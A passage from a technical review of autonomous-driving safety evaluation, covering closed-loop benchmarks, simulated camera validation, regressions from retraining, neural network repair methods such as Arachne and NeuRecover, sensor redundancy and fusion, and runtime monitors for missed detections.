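NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives, comes closer to measuring safety. It scores a planned path on whether it avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress, as well as on time to collision and comfort. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published NAVSIM results with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator. The rank correlation was 0.90, whereas earlier work had found no reliable relationship between ADE or FDE and closed-loop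 results. Multiplying together only the collision, road and progress measures gave a score that correlated equally well with the Bench2Drive results.

That is encouraging, but only eight models had complete results on both benchmarks, so the 95% interval around 0.90 runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that some models still rank differently in the two kinds of test. It recommends using at least one test of each kind and naming the benchmark whenever a model is claimed to be the best.

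Closed-loop benchmarks usually report the share of the route completed, the collision rate and a driving score. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) also measures sudden changes in steering and acceleration, because plans that differ from one moment to the next can make the car unstable. CARLA's original driving score multiplies route completion by a penalty for each infraction, which is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route therefore gets the same score as one that stops safely halfway. Anyone assessing safety should look at collisions separately, including their speed and whom the car hit.

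*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) reports a substantial number of catastrophic failures by recent end-to-end planners in safety-critical scenarios. Many resulted from plans that violated physical limits or safety requirements. Some of these failures could occur even with perfect recognition, so a collision rate alone doesn't measure misperception.

Evaluators can isolate the effect of recognition by changing only the images and observing how the driving changes. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation* (Delcore, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, tested two end-to-end models, UniAD and ST-P3, under 24 conditions of weather, lighting, image distortion and sensor failure. Its Total Risk measure combines the time to an incident, the distance and the severity of the impact. Evaluators can compare a model's score with its own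 score under normal conditions, so the measure needs no object list.

Both models produce intermediate outputs, such as detected objects, and these failed in opposite ways when cameras stopped working. UniAD detected no objects, while ST-P3 produced noisy detections of objects that weren't there. A safeguard that checks for an implausibly empty road might catch the first failure but not the second. Delcore also trained software to use the intermediate outputs to predict how much the risk increased. Its predictions were reliable when it was trained on severe conditions and tested on milder ones, but very poor the other way round. Developers who test only in light rain would have little basis for predicting what happens in a storm. Delcore tested only two research models, so the thesis can't show how common either failure is in production cars.

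Evaluators of vision-language models need to check the model's answers about a scene as well as its planned path. *Lumos* tests answers about simulated scenes, but a model could correctly answer that a pedestrian is crossing and still plan a path that would hit her. Evaluators could make two versions of a scene, one with the pedestrian and one without, and compare the answers and the paths. If the answer changes and the path does not, recognition is not affecting the driving as it should. The model then needs the same closed-loop collision tests as any other driving system.

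### Validating the simulated camera

In a closed-loop test of an end-to-end model, a simulated camera has to generate every image. Annex F of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's framework describes how to validate such a camera. The aim is for simulated and real vehicles to give consistent results under perception disturbances, such as fog or glare, but the annex begins with ideal conditions. If developers tested fog first and the results differed, they couldn't tell whether the fault was in the simulated fog or in the basic model of the camera. Once the simulated and real results agree in ideal conditions, developers add the disturbance and compare them again. The annex is reference material, and the association says its numerical values are not definitive, so developers still have to justify how large a difference they accept.

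The framework's physical models suggest what to compare. In uniform fog, an object's contrast $C$ falls with distance $d$, at a rate set by the attenuation coefficient $\sigma$:

$$C = e^{-\sigma d}, \qquad \sigma \approx \frac{3}{V}$$

Here $V$ is the visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 100 metres, a pedestrian should keep about 41% of her contrast at 30 metres and 17% at 60 metres. Engineers can photograph a test target in real fog, measure the visibility and check whether the simulated target fades at the same rate. Expressing fog as visibility also gives it a physical unit, which Pettersen and Zhu's intensity scale lacked. The formula is not enough at night, when fog scatters the light from lamps into a bright haze that the simulator must reproduce separately.

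A camera sets its exposure from the average brightness of the previous image, so when a car leaves a tunnel, the first images can be so bright that a vehicle ahead disappears. A simulator that gives every image a perfect exposure would not reproduce this error. To check how well a simulator reproduces glare, developers can expose a real camera and the simulated one to the same change in brightness, then compare how long the detector takes to find the vehicle again. If the simulated camera recovers half a second too early, the simulation will give a car at 50 km/h about 7 metres too much room to stop.

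## Correcting the model by retraining and by repair

When tests show that a car hits pedestrians its network classifies as riders, engineers can change the planner to brake for both, or they can correct the network. The usual way to correct the network is to collect and label more images of the situation in which it fails, add them to the training data and retrain it.

### Why retraining causes new errors

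Training changes each parameter, or weight, $w$ in small steps that reduce the loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training images:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The loss is normally an average over all images, and most weights affect many classes. A step that improves the detection of pedestrians at night may therefore make the network worse at recognising cyclists by day, and training still takes that step if the average loss falls.

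Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NEURECOVER*, measured how many errors retraining can introduce. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, dogs and trucks, then retrained it with additional images, including ones it had classified wrongly. Retraining corrected about 970 errors on the 10,000 test images but introduced about 825 new ones, so accuracy rose only from 74.6% to 76.0%, a net gain of about 145 images. An engineer who had already examined the old model's errors for safety would have to examine hundreds of new ones.

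Some of these regressions probably came from random choices during training rather than from the added images. The retraining started from scratch, and those choices can make two networks differ even when they are trained on the same data. Engineers can measure this effect by retraining once on the old data alone and counting the regressions.

New data can also cause regressions by changing how often each class appears in the training set. If engineers add 5,000 pedestrians at night and no empty night roads, the network may learn to associate darkness with pedestrians and report more phantom pedestrians. They should also add similar scenes without pedestrians and keep the old images in the training set.

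Another safeguard is a penalty for getting worse on the set $C$ of images that the old model handled correctly. In its simplest form, the new loss is:

$$L_{new} = L + \frac{\lambda}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \ell(x)$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the loss on a single image. A larger $\lambda$ preserves more of the network's old behaviour but limits how much retraining can correct its errors. Tokui and colleagues mention two retraining methods that use penalties of this general kind.

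### Losses that give dangerous errors more weight

Engineers can also make dangerous errors count for more during training. If a detector gives a real pedestrian a confidence of $p$, a common loss is $-\ln p$, which grows as the confidence falls. A safety-weighted loss multiplies each object's loss by a weight $c_i$ that reflects its criticality:

$$L = \sum_i c_i\,\ell_i$$

In an invented training image, one pedestrian is 15 metres ahead of the car and 20 people are on distant pavements. The detector gives the near pedestrian a confidence of 0.3 and each of the others 0.6. Her loss is 1.20 and theirs add up to 10.2, so she accounts for only 11% of the total. Giving her loss a weight of 10 raises her share to 54%, which makes training focus much more on correcting the detector's error on her.

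If every pedestrian gets the same extra weight $r$, however, the result may be little more than a lower confidence threshold. Suppose 20% of the image regions that look a certain way contain a pedestrian. A network trained with the ordinary loss should learn a confidence of $p = 0.2$ for them. With the extra weight, the confidence that minimises the loss is:

$$p' = \frac{rp}{rp + 1 - p}$$

For $r = 5$ this is 0.56, so the detector now reports these regions at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the old detector's threshold to 0.17 would have had the same effect without retraining. To find out whether a weighted loss has improved recognition, evaluators should adjust the thresholds until both detectors produce the same number of phantoms and then compare the critical pedestrians each one misses.

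Loss weights that differ between objects influence which features the network learns, but they also pass the faults of the criticality measure on to the network. For example, weighting the loss by EPSM's severity rating would train the network less strongly to detect children than adults.

Engineers can treat box positions in a similar way. A loss based on the USC measure would penalise a box that is half a metre too far away more than one that is half a metre too close. The model should then tend to place boxes too close to the car, which makes the planner brake earlier but also brake unnecessarily more often. All these losses require retraining, which can cause regressions.

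### Arachne

DNN repair changes only selected weights in the network. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) introduced a repair method called Arachne. It starts with images the network gets wrong, $I_{neg}$, and images it gets right, $I_{pos}$, and needs no further training data.

Arachne first looks for weights that contribute to the error. It considers only the weights leading into the network's last layer and calculates two values for each. The gradient of the loss shows how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the error. The forward impact, which is the weight multiplied by the signal that reaches it, shows how much the weight contributes to the output. Arachne keeps every weight that no other weight beats on both values. In this invented example it would keep A, B and D, but not C, because B is higher on both:

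| Weight | Gradient | Forward impact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Only about five weights per repair remained in the experiments. Arachne then searches for new values for them by particle swarm optimisation. Each of 100 particles is a list $x$ of candidate values, and the search moves it at a velocity $v$:

$$v_{t+1} = \chi\,\big(v_t + u_1(p_l - x_t) + u_2(p_g - x_t)\big), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}$$

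The term with $p_l$ pulls the particle towards the best values it has found so far, and the term with $p_g$ pulls it towards the best values that any particle has found. The factors $u_1$ and $u_2$ are random, and $\chi$ damps the movement. The search runs for up to 100 rounds. A fitness function determines which values are best:

$$fitness = \frac{N_{patched}+1}{L(I_{neg})+1} + \frac{N_{intact}+1}{L(I_{pos})+1}$$

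$N_{patched}$ is the number of errors that the new values correct, and $N_{intact}$ is the number of images that were classified correctly before and still are. Because the losses are in the denominators, small improvements count even when they do not yet change a classification.

Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. For CIFAR-10 they used a network called VGG16 and deliberately stopped its training early. Its most frequent error was to classify cats as dogs. They gave Arachne five of these errors and 200 correct images, and retrained the network on the same images for comparison. These are the average results on test images:

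| Class | Fixed by Arachne | Broken by Arachne | Fixed by retraining | Broken by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 90 | 6 | 200 | 4 |
| Dogs | 13 | 51 | 33 | 92 |
| Other eight classes | 3 | 41 | 316 | 356 |
| Total | 106 | 98 | 549 | 452 |

Arachne disturbed the other classes far less, but more than half of the images that the network newly misclassified were dogs. Arachne had mostly moved the boundary between cats and dogs, so the network classified more animals as cats. If the classes were pedestrians and riders, a shift towards pedestrians could be worthwhile, because the Japanese repair project rated classifying a pedestrian as a rider as riskier than the opposite error. Engineers would need to choose this trade-off deliberately, because the repair does not make the network better at telling the two classes apart.

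Retraining produced the larger net gain here, even though 205 images are very few to retrain on. The side effects of repeated repairs also accumulate. In another test, Sohn and colleagues tried to repair 20 single errors one after another in a fully trained network. They repaired 15, but accuracy on held-out images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, or about 115 additional errors on 5,000 images. They recommend the method as a stopgap until proper retraining is possible.

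A revised version of *Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) searches more layers and gives priority to weights that matter more for the errors than for correct images. It replaces the particle swarm with differential evolution, which creates a new candidate by adding the difference between two candidates to a third. The new fitness function gives each correctly classified image a score of 1 and each misclassified one $1/(1+loss)$, then multiplies the scores of the target errors by a factor $\alpha$.

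Across five networks, with three error types each, the revised Arachne method corrected 61.3% of target errors on images not used for the repair. Apricot, an earlier method that uses networks trained on parts of the data to guide the repair, corrected 10.2%. The comparison somewhat favours Arachne, because Sohn and colleagues shortened Apricot's training to keep its running time manageable.

The corrections could also cause new errors. With $\alpha = 10$, repairing the cat error raised accuracy for cats by 40 percentage points and lowered it for dogs by 37. With $\alpha = 1$, the changes were only 5.7 and 3.8 points. When Arachne targeted random errors instead of one type, it also caused some CIFAR-10 images that had been classified correctly to be misclassified. Their share is 0.31% in the paper's text but 3.1% in its table. Only the second figure fits the reported loss of about 14 correct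 images overall.

Results varied most on traffic signs, the test closest to driving. Among the ten most frequent errors, Arachne corrected all ten unseen cases of one type but none of the 50 km/h signs that the network read as 60. After Arachne was used to correct "no entry" signs read as "keep right", the network made this error two more times than before. Each type had only about 10 to 17 unseen cases, so chance could explain some of the variation. Even so, a team that wants to correct errors on one particular sign can't rely on an average of 61%.

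### NeuRecover

NeuRecover, a method by Tokui and colleagues at Fujitsu and the National Institute of Informatics, was designed to reduce regressions. It compares the final network with the version from one pass through the training data earlier, and identifies the images that went from being classified wrongly to correctly (improved images) and from correctly to wrongly (regressed images).

The method looks for weights that changed a lot during the last pass and have a strong effect on the regressed images. It then leaves out those that also have a strong effect on the improved ones:

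$$W = (B_{reg} \cap F_{reg}) \cap W_{diff} \setminus (B_{imp} \cap F_{imp})$$

$W_{diff}$ contains the weights that changed most. The sets $B$ and $F$ contain the weights with the largest gradients and forward impacts for each group of images. The idea is that an error should be easier to undo if the network once handled the same input correctly.

This selection directly protects only a few correct cases. In one traffic-sign test, about 167 images had improved in the last pass, whereas the network classified more than 12,000 correctly. The others depend on the fitness function, in which NeuRecover replaces Arachne's counts with shares:

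$$fitness = \frac{N_{patched}/|I_{neg}|+1}{L(I_{neg})+1} + \alpha\,\frac{N_{intact}/|I_{pos}|+1}{L(I_{pos})+1}$$

In this formula, a higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to preserving correct images, whereas in the revised Arachne it gives more weight to correcting errors, so copying a setting from one tool to the other would have the opposite of the intended effect.

The change from counts to shares can reverse the verdict on a repair. Take five errors with a loss of 2.0 and 200 correct images with a loss of 0.05. An invented repair corrects three errors and breaks two correct images, which changes the losses to 0.8 and 0.06:

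| Fitness function | Before | After | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arachne (original version) | 191.8 | 190.0 | Reject |
| NeuRecover with α = 1 | 2.24 | 2.77 | Accept |

Arachne's original function rejects the repair because 200 correct images outweigh five errors. With hundreds of errors and few correct images, it would accept repairs that cause many regressions. NeuRecover's balance does not depend on how many images the engineers collected.

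Tokui and colleagues compared NeuRecover with retraining and with their own implementation of the original Arachne, using three networks and the same three image collections. In one test the target was again cats classified as dogs. The counts below follow from the published rates for a VGG16 network with 339 target errors and 8,088 correct test images:

| Method | Target errors corrected | Correct images broken | Change in total correct images |
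|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 16 | 40 | +33 |
| Arachne | 113 | 301 | −100 |
| Retraining | 59 | 400 | +123 |

NeuRecover caused by far the fewest regressions, but it also corrected less than 5% of the target errors. It broke 2.5 correct images for each target error it corrected, compared with 2.7 for Arachne, so most of its advantage in this test came from changing less. NeuRecover had a lower ratio than Arachne in five of the six tests of this kind, sometimes by a wide margin. In all six tests, every method broke at least two correct images for each target error it corrected. The total number of correct images could still rise, because the methods also corrected other errors.

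When any correction was welcome, retraining gave higher accuracy than NeuRecover in all nine published comparisons. In three of them, it also caused fewer new errors on images the network had previously classified correctly. For a small network that reads traffic signs, retraining corrected about 217 errors and introduced 130, while NeuRecover corrected 64 and introduced 204. Some of the networks were inaccurate before correction. One recognised only 54% of the traffic signs, so its results are weak evidence about well-trained networks.

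Tokui and colleagues discussed targeted repair with practitioners from more than ten companies, who agreed that it matters. Their examples included a stop sign that the network mistakes for anything else, and any sign that it mistakes for "go ahead". A repair tool therefore has to let engineers target errors by the sign's true class as well as by the class the network predicts.

Fujitsu also tried regression-controlled repair in a case study with 10,186 images of cars in seven classes. The National Institute of Informatics reports that experiments in autumn 2022 confirmed that the approach works, but the application was security, not driving. The dataset averages 1,455 images per class. If a fifth of them were used for testing, finding no regressions in a class would only show that its regression rate is below about 1%.

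### Repairing several types according to risk

A driving network usually needs several corrections at once, and repairing one type of error can undo the repair of another. Li Calsi and colleagues address this with distributed repair (DistrRep). For each dangerous misclassification, the method finds the responsible weights and searches for a separate fix. It then merges the fixes into one network according to the risk levels of the errors.

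The merging step matters most when two fixes change the same weight. For example, the fix for pedestrians classified as riders might raise a weight from 0.40 to 0.65, while the fix for trains classified as buses lowers it to 0.30. One simple solution would be to average the two values according to the risk of each error. If the pedestrian error counts ten times as much, the merged value is (10 × 0.65 + 0.30)/11, or 0.62. This keeps most of the pedestrian fix but may not correct the train error at all. Fixes that change different weights can also interfere, because their effects combine later in the network. Engineers therefore have to test the merged network, even if each fix worked alone.

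Li Calsi and colleagues tested the method on three networks with driving images and requirements from the automotive partners. They report that it was more effective than retraining-based baselines and than repair methods that ignored risk. According to the press release, the result on the benchmark of 12 misperception types shows that repairing several types is feasible, but the release gives no error rates. The comparison supports using risk levels in the merging step, but it covers only the classification of objects already cut out of the images and does not show whether the remaining rate of dangerous errors was low enough for a car.

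The project's later evaluation is more useful to a safety engineer because it measures 16 types of misclassification separately, so a team can see which types did not improve and find another safeguard for them.

### Generated images and changed network blocks

Repairing existing weights is less promising when the network fails because its training images contained nothing like the conditions on the road. Researchers at Kyushu University developed DeepRepair for this situation in 2021. The National Institute of Informatics explains that DeepRepair uses style transfer, which gives one image the visual character of another. If a camera produces unfamiliar noise and the network begins to fail, DeepRepair transfers features of the images it got wrong to the existing training images. Engineers then train the network on the altered images, whose labels they already have.

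DeepRepair doesn't require anyone to describe the noise in words or formulas, and it can use a few failed images to alter many training images. But it still retrains the network, so engineers have to check for regressions. Style transfer can also erase small details. If it blurs a distant pedestrian beyond recognition and the image keeps the label "pedestrian", the network learns to report people in noise.

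The university was also involved in *ArchRepair*, by Qi, Wang and colleagues, which jointly optimises the architecture and weights of a block (a group of neighbouring layers). This can help when no set of weights would let the existing architecture separate two classes, a case that Sohn and colleagues explicitly exclude for Arachne. However, a new block can need more computing time. Engineers would have to measure how long the changed network takes on the vehicle's own computer, because a more accurate detection that arrives later may leave less room to brake.

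### Larger networks and guaranteed repairs

Most of this work used convolutional networks, which process an image with small filters. Many newer recognition systems use transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image to each other. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) adapts repair to a vision transformer with 12 blocks, searching for faulty weights in its feed-forward layers, which contain about 4.7 million weights per block.

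RepTran scores each neuron in these layers. The score is high if the neuron is strongly active on misclassified images and if its activity varies differently on those images than on correctly classified ones. RepTran then multiplies Arachne's two values for each weight by the score of the neuron it connects to. It selects the weights with the highest results and uses differential evolution to search for new values for them.

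In 18 tests on two collections of everyday photographs, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, RepTran's average repair rate was 74.7%, compared with 17.1% for Arachne. A repair took about eight minutes on average. Arachne had corrected 61.3% of target errors in its own tests on convolutional networks, which suggests that repair methods do not transfer easily between types of network. Each of the 18 error types had only 8 to 42 test cases, so the average is much more reliable than the result for any one type. For example, if a method corrects six of eight errors, the 95% interval for its true repair rate runs from 35% to 97%.

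Another group of methods calculates new weights with a mathematical solver and guarantees the result for specified inputs. Ishimoto and colleagues describe PRoViT, which ensures that a vision transformer correctly classifies every image in a chosen repair set. It changes only the last layer, because the calculation would otherwise become too large. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that can change several layers. The researchers tested it on networks for handwritten digits, everyday photographs and aircraft collision avoidance. They report that it was more efficient and generalised better than two earlier methods with guarantees.

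Such a guarantee would be valuable for a fixed set of traffic signs but much less so for pedestrians, because a repaired network may classify all 50 pedestrians in the repair set correctly and still misclassify another pedestrian in a different coat. The solver also does not check for regressions on images outside the specified set, so the team has to test for them as usual.

### From classifiers to full detectors

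The main repair experiments all used classifiers, which receive an image and choose its class:

| Method | Images | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Arachne, original | Clothing, everyday objects, traffic signs | Retraining |
| Arachne, revised | The same, plus faces and short texts | Apricot |
| NeuRecover | Clothing, everyday objects, traffic signs | Arachne, retraining |
| DistrRep | Objects cut out of driving images | Retraining, repair without risk levels |
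| RepTran | Everyday objects | Arachne, random choice of weights, PRoViT |

Repair is harder to define for a full detector, which has to locate objects as well as classify them. An image that a classifier gets wrong has one correct answer, but a street image may contain 30 objects, of which the detector finds 27, misses two and misplaces one, so the same image belongs to both $I_{neg}$ and $I_{pos}$. Most detectors also apply the same weights at every position in the image. A change that makes the detector report one missed pedestrian may therefore produce phantom objects wherever the background looks similar, and a fitness function that counts only real objects would not penalize them.

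Some detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify each region. The classification stage is similar to the classifiers in these experiments, so a team could try repairing a confusion between pedestrians and riders there. This would not help when the detector proposes no region for a pedestrian. These experiments therefore provide the least support for repairing one of the most dangerous errors, failing to report a pedestrian in the car's path.

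*An Empirical Study to Repair Deep Object Detectors* (Yue, 2023) examines the repair of complete detectors, whose errors can come from differences between the training images and the real world. Retraining with suitable data is the better choice for misses and phantoms until such repairs have succeeded on them in driving scenes. Repair is more suitable for an urgent, well-defined confusion between classes, especially if the team can accept more errors in the opposite direction.

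### Checking the model before and after a correction

The same check works for retraining and for repair:

1. Before changing anything, the team saves the old model with its confidence thresholds, names the target error and writes down the limit for every other error type. It also decides that no high-risk type may get worse.
2. It divides the known failures by drive, using some for the correction and keeping the others for testing.
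3. It runs the old and new models on the same test images and counts how many errors of each type disappeared and how many appeared.
4. It examines every new high-risk error by hand.
5. It repeats the comparison on fresh images that nobody has used to choose or adjust the correction.

The following invented results show why the third step needs both counts for each type:

| Error | Risk | Before | Disappeared | Appeared | After |
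|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian classified as rider (target) | High | 40 | 22 | 3 | 21 |
| Pedestrian not reported | High | 30 | 4 | 9 | 35 |
| Rider classified as pedestrian | Medium | 50 | 5 | 19 | 64 |
| Bus classified as truck | Low | 200 | 60 | 20 | 160 |
| Total | | 320 | 91 | 51 | 280 |

The total fell by 40 and the target error almost halved, but the new model misses more pedestrians. To judge whether such a change could be due to chance, the team can treat each changed case as a coin toss, since a correction with no real effect on missed pedestrians would be as likely to add an error as to remove one. There would then be a 13% chance that at least 9 of 13 changes were for the worse, so the data neither prove a regression nor rule one out. The team should hold the model back and collect more cases. For riders classified as pedestrians, the corresponding chance is only 0.3%.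 That regression is almost certainly real, and the team has to decide whether the gain for pedestrians justifies it.

The team needs to compare the models on fresh images, where both can fail, because the known failures exaggerate any new model's improvement. The team selected those images because the old model got them wrong, so the old model scores zero on them and almost any change will correct a few borderline cases. Trying ten corrections and keeping the one with the best test result creates a similar bias, since part of its lead is probably luck. The team should therefore leave one set of drives unused until it has chosen a model, and replace that set once the results have influenced another change.

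Finally, the team should rerun the closed-loop scenarios with the new model in the complete driving software. Even if a correction lowers the error count, it can change the confidence values or make a pedestrian's class alternate more often from one image to the next, which may cause the tracker to lose people it previously followed.

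## Containing the errors that remain in operation

Even the best-corrected model will miss some pedestrians on the road. Safeguards outside the model have to catch those misses or keep the car slow enough to limit the harm. Many of these safeguards rely on redundancy, a second way to detect the same object.

### How much a second channel helps

Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either reports someone. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian only once in 1,000,000 cases. But some causes affect both channels, such as heavy snow or a parked van that hides the person from every sensor on the roof. If $p$ is each channel's miss rate and $\beta$ is the share of misses with a common cause, the joint miss rate is:

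$$p_{both} = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

With $\beta$ at 5%, the first term is 1 in 20,000 and the second is less than 1 in 1,000,000. The shared causes therefore account for almost all the joint misses:

| Change | Pedestrians missed by both channels |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 20,000 |
| Halve each channel's miss rate | 1 in 40,000 |
| Halve the share of common causes | 1 in 39,000 |
| Add a third channel with the same common causes | 1 in 20,000 |

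Common causes can also be in the software. Two networks may both miss children because the same annotators left children out of the labels. A single network that uses data from both sensors counts as one channel in this calculation, since an error in its weights affects all its outputs.

Each channel's own miss rate isn't enough to calculate how often both miss the same person. A team has to count these joint misses directly, and supporting a rate of 1 in 20,000 takes about 60,000 independent encounters without a joint miss. Braking when either channel reports a pedestrian also roughly doubles the number of phantom detections. Requiring both channels to agree would remove most phantom detections, but the car would then miss about 1 pedestrian in 500.

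### Fusion when a sensor fails

Many research systems merge camera and lidar data inside one network. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, degraded each sensor in turn on nuScenes and measured mAP:

| Input | Undisturbed | Camera degraded | Lidar degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 35.6 | 20.9 | – |
| Lidar only | 64.7 | – | 34.1 |
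| Both | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |

Fusion almost made up for the degraded camera but not for the degraded lidar. Kumar and colleagues simulated the damage by blurring patches of the images and deleting lidar points at random. Real fog removes distant reflections first, so it could do more harm at long range.

Losing the lidar completely can be much worse. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) report in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* that standard fusion networks fell to 0.0 mAP without lidar, even though the cameras still worked, because the networks had come to depend on lidar during training. The researchers added a camera path that needs no lidar, and trained the system with lidar missing from a quarter of the samples and cameras missing from another quarter. These changes raised the score without lidar to up to 34.7 mAP, close to the camera-only score in the table.

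*MambaFusion* (2026) describes another network trained with random sensor loss, which kept 85.2% of its mAP without cameras and 67.3% without lidar. The paper says this preserves essential safety margins, but mAP can't support that claim, because the third lost without lidar could be distant parked cars or pedestrians in front of the vehicle.

Adding a sensor can also make detection worse. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, used recordings of real rain, fog and snow to test what a camera adds to lidar and radar. Their method, Reliability-Aware Fusion (RAF), estimates how reliable each part of the image is and reduces the influence of the unreliable parts. These are the average precision scores for one of their two base systems:

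| Camera image | Lidar and radar | With camera | With camera and RAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 77.0 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| Partly obscured | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.1 |
| Fully obscured | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 |

In the other system, an obscured camera lowered the score from 38.8 to 25.4, and RAF raised it to 38.4. The method worked only when people had labelled whole recordings as clear, partly obscured or fully obscured. Without those labels, the reliability estimate lowered accuracy.

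Adding the camera and RAF to the first system cut its speed from 5.4 to 4.2 outputs a second. A car at 50 km/h travels about 0.7 metres in the extra 0.05 seconds each output takes. Even with RAF, the score fell from 82.0 in normal weather to 60.4 in heavy snow, which degrades all three sensors. The evaluation covered only saloon cars, so there are no figures for pedestrians. *SAMFusion* (2025) notes that researchers usually validate fusion only on data from favourable weather.

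### Consistency over time and between sensors

Because a pedestrian 20 metres ahead cannot vanish in a tenth of a second, software can compare successive outputs and flag sudden disappearances, impossible speeds or classes that keep changing. In Tempe, such a check could have slowed the car when the class assigned to the woman began to alternate, 3.8 seconds before impact. The check needs little computing, but keeping vanished objects in the list also makes phantom objects last longer. It cannot find a pedestrian whom the detector never reported, and it may miss a reported position that drifts gradually, as in the sequences that Sadeghi and colleagues constructed.

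Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, combine a check over time with one between sensors. Their software compares the distance from a depth camera, $d_{cam}$, with a lidar distance. If the difference $r$ exceeds a lower limit $\tau_1$, the software starts to replace the camera's value with a corrected one, $d_{cor}$, which it derives from recent measurements. In its simplest form, the rule is:

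$$d = (1-w)\,d_{cam} + w\,d_{cor}, \qquad w = \frac{r-\tau_1}{\tau_2-\tau_1}$$

The weight $w$ stays between 0 and 1. With limits of 1 and 3 metres, a difference of 2 metres would give the two values equal weight. Under strong corruption, the distance error was 35% lower than with the best of five forecasting methods. The test vehicle was a small model car driven indoors at up to 2 m/s, so the result is only early evidence for road vehicles. If the lidar drops out, the software uses only the corrected value and has no second sensor to check it against.

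### Uncertainty estimates and unfamiliar inputs

The uncertainty estimate that needs the least computation is the detector's own confidence. If it is well calibrated, 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. But networks are often overconfident, and a missed pedestrian may have no box and therefore no confidence value. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested whether a lidar detector's highest confidence in each frame could reveal missed objects. This measure did worse than chance, probably because crowded frames contain both more misses and more easily recognised objects, which raise the highest confidence.

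Another method is to run several separately trained networks and measure how much they disagree. Running five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one, and they may all miss the same person if their shared training data contained no one similar.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors into three kinds. Some check whether the system is within its operational design domain, some whether the input resembles the training data, and others whether the model is likely to be wrong. The paper's application is runway detection for aircraft, but the difference between unfamiliar inputs and likely errors matters for cars too, because a detector can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and still miss a person in a familiar one.

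Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, measured that difference on everyday photographs. Their detector found 64.3% of the people across all the images. It did hardly better on the images accepted by each of three standard monitors for unfamiliar inputs, where it found 65.1 to 65.5%.

The researchers trained their own monitor on images in which the detector had missed someone. It compares the detector's internal signals with a description of the image from DINO, a large general-purpose vision network, and raises an alarm if the two don't match. With the threshold set to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone, recall on accepted images rose to 84.5%. On images with rain, snow or fog, recall rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%.

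This monitor requires a second large network, and the paper leaves the added delay for future work. Rejecting an image also has different consequences in a car than in a photo collection, because the car is still moving and has to rely on another sensor or slow down.

### Testing the monitor itself

A monitor can also miss errors and raise false alarms. Researchers often summarise both with the AUROC, the probability that a random frame with a missed object gets a higher alarm score than a random frame without one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. But a car has to use one alarm threshold, and the AUROC doesn't show how often the monitor misses errors or raises false alarms at that threshold.

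A monitor with a higher AUROC can still overlook more of a detector's misses, as the results in *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) show. On KITTI, with one camera detector, the new monitor had an AUROC of 0.91 but overlooked 21% of the frames with a miss. An older monitor had an AUROC of 0.89 and overlooked only 6%. On BDD100K, with another detector, the new monitor's AUROC was only 0.72, yet it overlooked 3%. That low figure isn't enough to recommend it, because a monitor that raised an alarm on every frame would overlook none. The published F1-score implies that about three in ten of the new monitor's alarms in this test were false.

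TRIM, the monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues developed, uses statistics from the detector's internal signals over four frames. It tries to flag every frame in which the detector misses an object up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. The following counts per 1,000 frames follow from the published rates:

| Share of misses that TRIM catches | Frames with a miss: caught | Frames with a miss: overlooked | False alarms |
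|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76 | 76 | 203 |
| 80% | 122 | 31 | 425 |
| 95% | 145 | 8 | 643 |

At the strictest setting, a car that slowed down at every alarm would slow down in 79% of frames. TRIM still did slightly better than the same monitor limited to one frame, and its final network takes only 0.16 milliseconds to run on an ordinary processor. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as a supervisory signal that needs little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

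False alarms become an even bigger problem when dangerous misses are rare. About 15% of the test frames contained a miss. Suppose instead that one frame in 10,000 contains a dangerous miss, and that a much better monitor catches 95% of these misses but also raises an alarm on 5% of the other frames. It would raise more than 500 false alarms for every correct one. Evaluators should therefore recalculate the results for the miss rate they expect on the road.

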